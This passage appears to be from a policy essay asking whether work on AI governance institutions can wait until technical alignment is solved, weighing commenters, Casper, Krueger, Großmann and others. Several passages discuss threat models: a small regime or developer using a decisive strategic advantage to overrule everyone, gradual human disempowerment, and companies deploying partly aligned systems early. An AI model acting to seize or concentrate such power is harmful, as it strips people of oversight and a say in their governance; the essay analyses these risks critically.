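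A critic can fairly ask who trusts these experts and whether the public has any say in choosing them. In 2025 a record 74 people took GovAI's three-month fellowship, and alumni of its programmes went to Google DeepMind, the US Senate and Britain's AI Security Institute. So the programmes supply staff to a company and to the public bodies that oversee or test its products. Pi adds that many evaluation organisations have the same funders as policy institutes that recommend evaluations as the main tool of governance.

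The 2023 survey shows a similar overlap. Dafoe answered it as an employee of Google DeepMind, and the other respondents included Holden Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy. Schuett and colleagues acknowledged that they had probably favoured experts they knew. They also hoped that good practice at companies would inform standards and eventually law, which would give company staff an early say in the rules they must obey. This resembles the close-knit network that Ahmed and colleagues described.

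But the complaint about a closed circle concerns democracy, not solutionism, and hiring more political scientists wouldn't answer it. Constitutional lawyers who designed AI policy in private would deserve the same complaint, even if none of them had ever seen a model test. An open assembly of citizens could still be solutionist if it voted to rely on tests alone.

Defenders can reply that these researchers give advice and leave the decisions to elected governments. GovAI points out that public bodies are short of expertise, and a ministry without its own advisers may have to depend on what companies tell it. Members of the group have also asked for wider participation. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted historians and social scientists to join the discussion, and Dafoe hoped the field would become a "Metropolis" with close ties to other disciplines instead of an isolated "Island". Experts surveyed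 by GovAI researchers generally agreed that several kinds of stakeholders should help set thresholds for advanced AI.

This answers the charge of insularity well, but it answers the complaint about democracy less well, because most of the people invited in would also be experts. GovAI has also helped to collect data from more than 200 surveys of public attitudes to AI. Officials can learn from these what people think, but the surveys don't give those people a vote. Public consultation has faults too. Pi notes that the responses collected for the 2025 French summit mostly reflected European and American views.

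The complaint is strongest when the question is about values rather than facts. Righetti can estimate how many deaths a more capable model might cause, but expertise can't determine whether a country should accept 12,000 expected deaths a year in exchange for the model's benefits. If experts presented their answer to that question as a technical finding, the complaint about democracy would become one about solutionism as well.

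When Schuett and colleagues asked respondents to their 2023 survey which practices were missing from the list, two of the suggestions were to involve the public in deciding how much risk is acceptable, one of them through citizens' assemblies. The closest of the original 50 statements was the duty to notify people whom a model will harm.

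## Can institutional problems wait for technical success?

Citizens' assemblies, treaties and new regulators take years to set up. On the ordering view, most of that work can wait until researchers have solved alignment, because technical success will either bring better institutions or make them much easier to build. Few people state this as a policy, but several hold parts of it, and one has made a serious argument for it.

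As general advice, waiting for technical success before working on institutional problems is mistaken. Some rules can wait for technical knowledge, but institutions already influence which safety methods people fund, test and adopt. Postponing all institutional work would therefore make technical success less likely and less useful. Those who favor waiting may still be right that very capable AI would make some coordination problems easier.

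### Three meanings of "downstream"

People who call institutions downstream of alignment may mean that institutions come later, that technical success will cause them, or that they matter less. Driving tests came after cars and exist because of them, but that doesn't make the tests unimportant or mean that governments were right to introduce them as late as they did.

Each meaning needs its own evidence. The claim about time can hold for a testing law but not for a duty to report accidents. The causal claim is a forecast of what people will do once they have a working method. The claim about importance is a comparison and belongs with the priority charge.

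These meanings are easy to confuse. A research director might notice that a testing law needs a test, then plan as though the test will produce the law, and end up treating the law as a detail. Only the causal claim, that technical success will produce the institutions, would justify leaving them alone for now. If institutions merely come later, someone still has to build them, and that work may have to start early.

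### The case for waiting

The best argument for the causal claim comes from the commenter under Casper's essay who thought that being smarter solves most coordination problems. The commenter rejected Casper's description of AI safety as a "neverending" institutional challenge. They expected humanity to hand over control within a few decades at most to a successor, perhaps aligned AI or people with enhanced intelligence. That successor would be very unlikely to face today's institutional problems.

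The commenter pointed out that institutions have changed before, as governments had to when the internet and widespread democracy arrived. They cared whether institutions made good decisions, not whether the present ones survived. On this view, many current disputes will become irrelevant, as disputes about stabling horses did when cars arrived, and it makes little sense to spend thirty years building an institution that will be obsolete in twenty.

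To get from there to the conclusion that institutions can wait, a defender needs roughly five premises:

1. People will learn to control or align AI systems far more capable than themselves.
2. Most coordination problems persist because people aren't intelligent or competent enough to solve them.
3. Whoever controls the new systems will use them to solve those problems.
4. The systems will arrive before the unsolved problems do irreversible harm.
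5. Technical success doesn't depend on improving institutions beforehand.

The commenter asserted only the second premise outright. They treated control or alignment as a condition, without predicting it. They never told anyone to stop building institutions, and they called the remaining social problems "finite" in size, though finite problems can still last for decades and do great damage. The commenter added that smarter agents could solve coordination problems with more integrity than people have shown in the past, but admitted to not expecting this. It is therefore doubtful that even the commenter would accept the third premise.

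Another commenter, writing under *How the AI safety community can counter safety washing*, added a premise that would greatly strengthen the argument. They imagined someone who had solved technical alignment and control and also held a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead so large that its holder could overrule everyone else. The commenter said this would basically be a win condition "for whatever else you could want". The holder could give orders instead of negotiating agreements, so they wouldn't need to coordinate with anyone. But only the holder and people who want the same things would win. The commenter also listed threats that would still need attention, including tyranny enforced by robots, mass unemployment and terrorism.

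### Would smarter people coordinate better?

In 2023, Krueger asked his audience to suppose that everybody woke up a thousand times smarter tomorrow. He said he had no idea what would happen, but he couldn't imagine that our present governance and norms would be sufficient. Many people would probably start exploiting flaws that they miss today because their minds are limited. For example, a tax loophole that now takes a team of lawyers to find might be obvious to every taxpayer.

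He then changed the example so that only Sam Altman woke up a million times smarter. The two cases correspond to AI aligned with its users and AI aligned with its developer. Krueger expected something like anarchy in the first case and an extreme concentration of power in the second. He allowed that people might adapt their norms if the change came smoothly enough, so his objection is strongest if AI improves quickly.

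Suppose two firms must each decide whether to release a model early. If both wait, each gets 3 points. If both release early, each gets 1. If only one releases early, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each firm therefore gains one point by releasing early, whatever its rival does. Greater intelligence would help a firm work this out sooner, but it wouldn't change the incentive.

Now suppose there is a fine for early release, and inspectors have some chance of detecting one. Waiting becomes the better choice when the expected fine, which is the chance of detection multiplied by the fine, is more than 1 point. With a fine of 5 points, inspectors have to catch more than one early release in five. Very capable AI might well raise the chance of detection from 10% to 90%, which would make the fine effective. But if nobody has the authority to impose a fine, the expected fine is zero however good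 the detection is.

The defender can reply that intelligent firms would set up such an authority themselves, because both prefer 3 points to 1. They may try, and better AI could help them draft the agreement, but they would still need a court or regulator to enforce it, and competition law might forbid it. Intelligence alone does solve some coordination problems. For example, two ambulance services that keep sending crews to the same accident want the same thing and lack only information. The premise that being smarter solves most coordination problems is therefore plausible when the problem is missing information, but much less plausible when someone profits from breaking the agreement.

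Anthropic, which builds and sells AI systems, has reached a similar conclusion about groups of AI agents. In a passage Großmann quotes, it wrote that coordination doesn't naturally emerge from greater intelligence or from aligning each agent individually.

### Technologies that already work

Casper says alignment would be enough if there were no catastrophic systemic effects and responsible people were in control. Both conditions concern what happens after technical success. His main example is nuclear technology. Engineers have virtually solved "nuclear alignment", since reactors reliably produce energy and bombs reliably destroy cities when their users want them to. Yet people remain in danger of nuclear war for institutional reasons.

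Decades of mastering the bomb have not produced a reliable way to prevent its use, which is good evidence against the idea that a reliable technology brings good institutions with it. The comparison is weaker against the commenter, whose hope rests on AI being able to think, because a warhead can't give advice. But if alignment means obedience, the advice will serve whoever asks for it, and two rival generals might each receive an excellent plan for winning.

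Casper also considered whether one coalition would monopolise transformative AI or the technology would spread. He thought a monopoly unlikely, because power is embedded in complex global structures and no country came to dominate the world with nuclear weapons in the 1940s. If the technology spreads, some developers will almost inevitably be malicious or reckless, while under a monopoly the outcome depends on the coalition's character and on whatever restrains it. In both cases, the premise that powerful AI will be put to good use is a political forecast that technical results can't confirm.

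Casper suspected that the commenter's argument depended on a small regime taking over from normal human institutions, and he warned that people could use such a belief to justify harmful actions. The commenter denied wanting or assuming a takeover, and the argument doesn't require one. But it offers no safeguard against one except the hope that whoever has the best systems will behave well.

Critch doubted that any technical field is sure to help humanity, because the effects of an advance depend on who receives it. An AI system that obeys its user can help that user write code for an unsafe AGI. Companies also use progress on alignment to release products sooner, since customers want systems that do as they are told. But Critch didn't think faster progress was always harmful. A long delay, for instance, might let computing power build up that a newly invented AGI could suddenly use.

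One reader objected that Critch's conclusion depended on how he defined alignment. If an obedient system destroys the world on somebody's orders, one can still say that researchers aligned it successfully. The reader also thought that work on obedience could be worth doing even if researchers didn't know who would use it, provided that systems with badly specified goals were a much larger danger than systems obeying the wrong people.

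To illustrate the reader's condition with invented numbers, suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% from systems with the wrong goals and 5% from obedient systems in the wrong hands, and treat these as separate possibilities that can be added. If research on obedience halves the first risk and doubles the second, the total falls from 25% to 20%. If the starting figures are swapped, the same research raises the total from 25% to 42.5%. The reader's defence of technical work therefore holds only in the first case.

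Institutions affect this calculation because they help determine how much harm obedient systems can do. If laws and oversight prevented obedience research from increasing the danger of misuse, the total in the second case would fall to 22.5%. Building institutions first can therefore turn a harmful technical advance into a helpful one, which is a reason not to wait for technical success.

Another reader described a more ambitious kind of alignment that might avoid the problem. An AI system could study what people value, as a researcher would, and adjust its goals as it learned more. If evolution had largely fixed human values, the system might reach much the same conclusions whoever built it. The reader called these assumptions strong and specific, and granted that in general an alignment technique might lead to different long-term results in North Korea and North America. Even if the assumptions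 are true, someone has to choose to build this kind of system and give up the chance to own an obedient one, before the technical success that is supposed to make politics easier.

### What safe laboratories are for

Technical work is still worthwhile despite these problems. Steven Byrnes compared alignment methods to biosafety level 4 (BSL-4), the strictest precautions for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. He complained that one institute was still studying viruses that could cause a pandemic under much weaker precautions, but he thought it would be crazy to call inventing BSL-4 a waste of time. A safe design is worth having even if some people ignore it, because others will use it and campaigners can demand it.

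Byrnes wanted several groups to work in parallel. Engineers would make the precautions cheap and easy to use while advocates persuaded laboratories to adopt them. Others would argue against doing the most dangerous research at all, and others would try to stop terrorists from causing a pandemic. Casper agreed that it was good to have BSL-4 and said he had never meant that alignment solutions shouldn't exist.

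The comparison supports the view that alignment is necessary but not sufficient, and it counts against waiting. If a safe outcome requires both a good method and its adoption, as in the earlier two-factor illustration, people can work on both at once. Byrnes's advocates could start by campaigning for existing precautions.

Casper also argued against concentrating on alignment because, judging from the history of wars and engineering disasters, he thought an AI catastrophe was very unlikely to result from the choices of people following the best safety practices of their time. Byrnes agreed that the chances were low, but replied that few people who drown are wearing life jackets, and that this is a reason to make life jackets and get people to wear them. Casper's argument also assumes that adequate practices exist. For systems much smarter than people, they may not exist yet, in which case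 even the most careful developer could cause a disaster.

### From one aligned system to a society of them

Großmann argues that alignment does not compose, meaning that success at one level doesn't guarantee success at the next. Developers might agree on what a system should do and still fail to build one that does it. If they succeed, several well-behaved systems might still behave badly as a group. A well-behaved group might do harm once it interacts with people, companies and governments.

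In one experiment he cites, Shen and colleagues built organisations of AI agents from models trained to follow Anthropic's written principles. The organisations achieved business goals more effectively than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. De Marzo and colleagues counted an agent as aligned if it followed its own default opinion. They found that pressure to conform could drive a whole population to the opposite opinion. Großmann acknowledges that the experiments use different notions of alignment and that none shows that the individual agents were perfectly aligned beforehand. The experiments show that good behaviour in single systems needn't carry over to groups, but not that perfectly aligned systems would fail together.

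His example from policing is closer to the effect that Casper had in mind. If a department sends more officers to one neighbourhood, they observe more crime there. A model trained on those observations then recommends sending still more officers. Ensign and colleagues showed that this loop can keep escalating even if the officers record crime accurately wherever they go. The model performs the task the department set, and a better model of the same kind wouldn't help, because the problem is how the department collects data and uses predictions.

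AI can also weaken institutions just by making ordinary actions easier. A planning office may rely, without having decided to, on objections taking an evening to write. If an assistant can write one in a second, a single campaigner can send the office thousands. Even if each objection is lawful and polite, and the assistant has obeyed its user every time, the office can no longer read them all and needs a new procedure. An AI system might be able to suggest one, but the office would still have to adopt it and persuade the public that it was fair.

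Casper cites *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and co-authors, for systemic effects of this kind. They argue that people could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human work, without a sudden takeover. Governments now have practical reasons to keep their citizens healthy and educated, because they need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Those reasons would weaken if AI systems provided the revenue and did the work. This could happen even if every system obeyed its instructions and every employer who replaced a worker made a sensible decision.

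A defender of the ordering view can answer that aligned advisers would notice the trend and warn people about it, which seems likely. But people would be losing the influence they needed to act on the warning, so the longer they waited, the less they could do. The argument remains a forecast, and Kulveit and co-authors can't show how far the process would go. Still, waiting would be an especially bad strategy for the problem they describe.

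One might object that alignment is meant to prevent catastrophes, not every harmful side effect. Großmann replies that this assumes people can identify the catastrophes in advance, even though small changes in a complex society can interact and grow in ways that are hard to foresee. His reply is fair but limited, because an overwhelmed planning office isn't an extinction risk, and he doesn't estimate how often problems of this size grow into disasters.

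### Before the breakthrough

The argument so far has assumed that researchers will succeed. According to the timing objection, their success itself depends on institutions. Someone has to fund the research, provide computing power, test the results and persuade companies to use them. OpenAI's Superalignment team had a technical plan, but no institution held the company to its promise to give the team computing power.

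Krueger argues that developers underinvest in safety partly because it puts them at a disadvantage, and one of his examples is keeping people involved in a system's decisions. An organisation may take weeks to discuss its results and decide what to do next, while an AI system could make the decision in milliseconds. A company that pauses to think will fall behind one that lets its AI carry on. A better alignment method doesn't remove this disadvantage unless it also removes the need for people to check.

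Partial success can even make things worse, an effect Krueger called the "ditch of danger". Nobody has much reason to deploy a system that hardly does what it is told. As its alignment improves, it becomes useful and profitable before it becomes trustworthy, so companies have a strong incentive to release it while it is still dangerous. If Krueger is right, institutions are needed most during this stage. The ordering view leaves this stage out because it treats technical success as a single event, after which institutional work can begin.

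Krueger illustrated the incentive with a system that would earn its developer a billion dollars and had a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. With about eight billion people alive, that is 8,000 expected deaths, but the developer's own risk of dying is only one in a million. Krueger said he wanted to think he wouldn't take the gamble, but that if such systems existed we would probably all die very quickly. At those odds, it would take about 700,000 independent gambles to make extinction as likely as not, so "very quickly" requires either a great many developers or a higher risk per gamble. His point that most of the risk falls on other people doesn't depend on the speed.

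The same incentive affects preparation for failures. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes how frontier AI safety policies concentrate on preventive measures, such as testing models and restricting their use, and neglect the capacity to coordinate a response if prevention fails. Companies underinvest in that capacity because its benefits are spread widely while the costs fall on a few. A company with perfectly behaved models would still have little reason to pay for an emergency system that mostly helped other people.

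There may also not be enough time to wait. Suppose a licensing agency takes six years to build, an alignment method arrives in year four and companies deploy much more capable systems in year five. If work on the agency starts now, it will be ready one year after deployment. If work starts when the method arrives, it will be ready five years after. Better AI might speed up the work, but it would have to cut six years to one to avoid that delay, and legislatures, courts and voters would still have to do their part at human speed.

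Somebody also has to decide that the technical problem has been solved. A company in a race has an interest in announcing success early, and its rivals have an interest in disputing the announcement. If governments want an independent judgment, they need a body with competent staff and access to the systems in place before the announcement. MIRI's call for a halt "until" researchers solve alignment would also require institutions before that point, to enforce the halt and to decide when to end it.

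*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by the research organisation Forethought, extends the objection to the years just after a breakthrough. Forethought expects rapid AI progress to bring many consequential decisions that are hard to reverse, including decisions about AI-enabled autocracies, claims to resources in space and digital beings that deserve moral consideration. It argues that people can't always delegate these decisions to future AI systems. If a company has already claimed an asteroid by the time a wise AI adviser exists, the adviser can recommend a fair way to share asteroids but can't restore the situation in which nobody owned one. The argument still allows that some problems are best left to better-informed successors.

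A defender might still argue that trying to build institutions early is politically hopeless. Chatham House, a London policy institute, notes that international regimes have rarely emerged from foresight alone. The Chernobyl disaster led to new norms of nuclear safety and transparency, and the 2008 financial crisis led to stronger capital requirements for banks. If this pattern holds for AI, campaigners may achieve little before the first serious failure.

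That would be a reason to expect delay, but it doesn't support the causal claim. In both examples a failure produced the institutions, not a technical success. Crises also shorten the time for decisions, which favours people who have a draft ready. Krueger's comparison with climate change also counts against the causal claim. He said that scientists have agreed about the problem for roughly forty years, and that the response shows how little agreement among experts guarantees. He concluded that people might have to forgo AI to a significant extent for a long time and should start preparing for that now, though a reader can accept the comparison without accepting that conclusion.

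Some rules should still wait. Legislators who write detailed requirements for overseeing superintelligence today may protect against the wrong danger, as Anthropic feared early testing laws would. It would be sensible to postpone rules whose content depends on an unknown technical fact, and proceed with those that help people discover such facts or preserve their ability to act later, such as rules requiring accident reports and access for inspectors. Casper's own priorities were government capacity, transparency and accountability, and preparation for disasters, none of which requires first knowing how to align a superintelligence.

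### What would settle the disagreement

Each of the five premises is at least partly empirical, but most people who argue about the ordering view do so without direct evidence for or against those premises.

| Premise | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People will learn to align much more capable AI | Methods that keep working when people can no longer check the results themselves | Failures that become more common or harder to detect as systems improve |
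| Intelligence solves most coordination problems | More capable agents with conflicting interests keep agreements that nobody enforces | More capable agents get better at breaking agreements undetected |
| Those in control will use AI to solve them | Leading companies and states give up real advantages to make agreements work | They use their best systems mainly to extend their lead |
| Success comes before irreversible harm | Slow changes in who holds power, and rapid technical progress | Laws, monopolies or weapons that nobody can easily undo |
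| Technical success doesn't depend on institutions | Companies adopt costly safety methods at similar rates with and without legal duties | Adoption rises when a law requires it and falls when competition increases |

The premise about intelligence is probably the easiest to test. Truong and colleagues, whom Großmann cites, propose putting AI agents in charge of a shared resource, such as computing power, and checking whether rules, monitoring and sanctions prevent overuse. Researchers could add groups without sanctions and vary how capable the agents are. If the most capable agents shared the resource well even when each could profit by cheating, that would support the commenter's view. But the agents may cooperate because developers trained them to, so researchers would also have to test agents instructed to serve rival owners.

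No experiment could settle one part of the disagreement. The commenter judges institutions only by whether they make good decisions, and so would have no objection to a wise successor that governed well. Someone who thinks people are entitled to a say in how they are governed would still object. Asking people afterwards whether they were satisfied wouldn't be enough, because living with AI systems may change the values people use to judge those systems, as Großmann points out.
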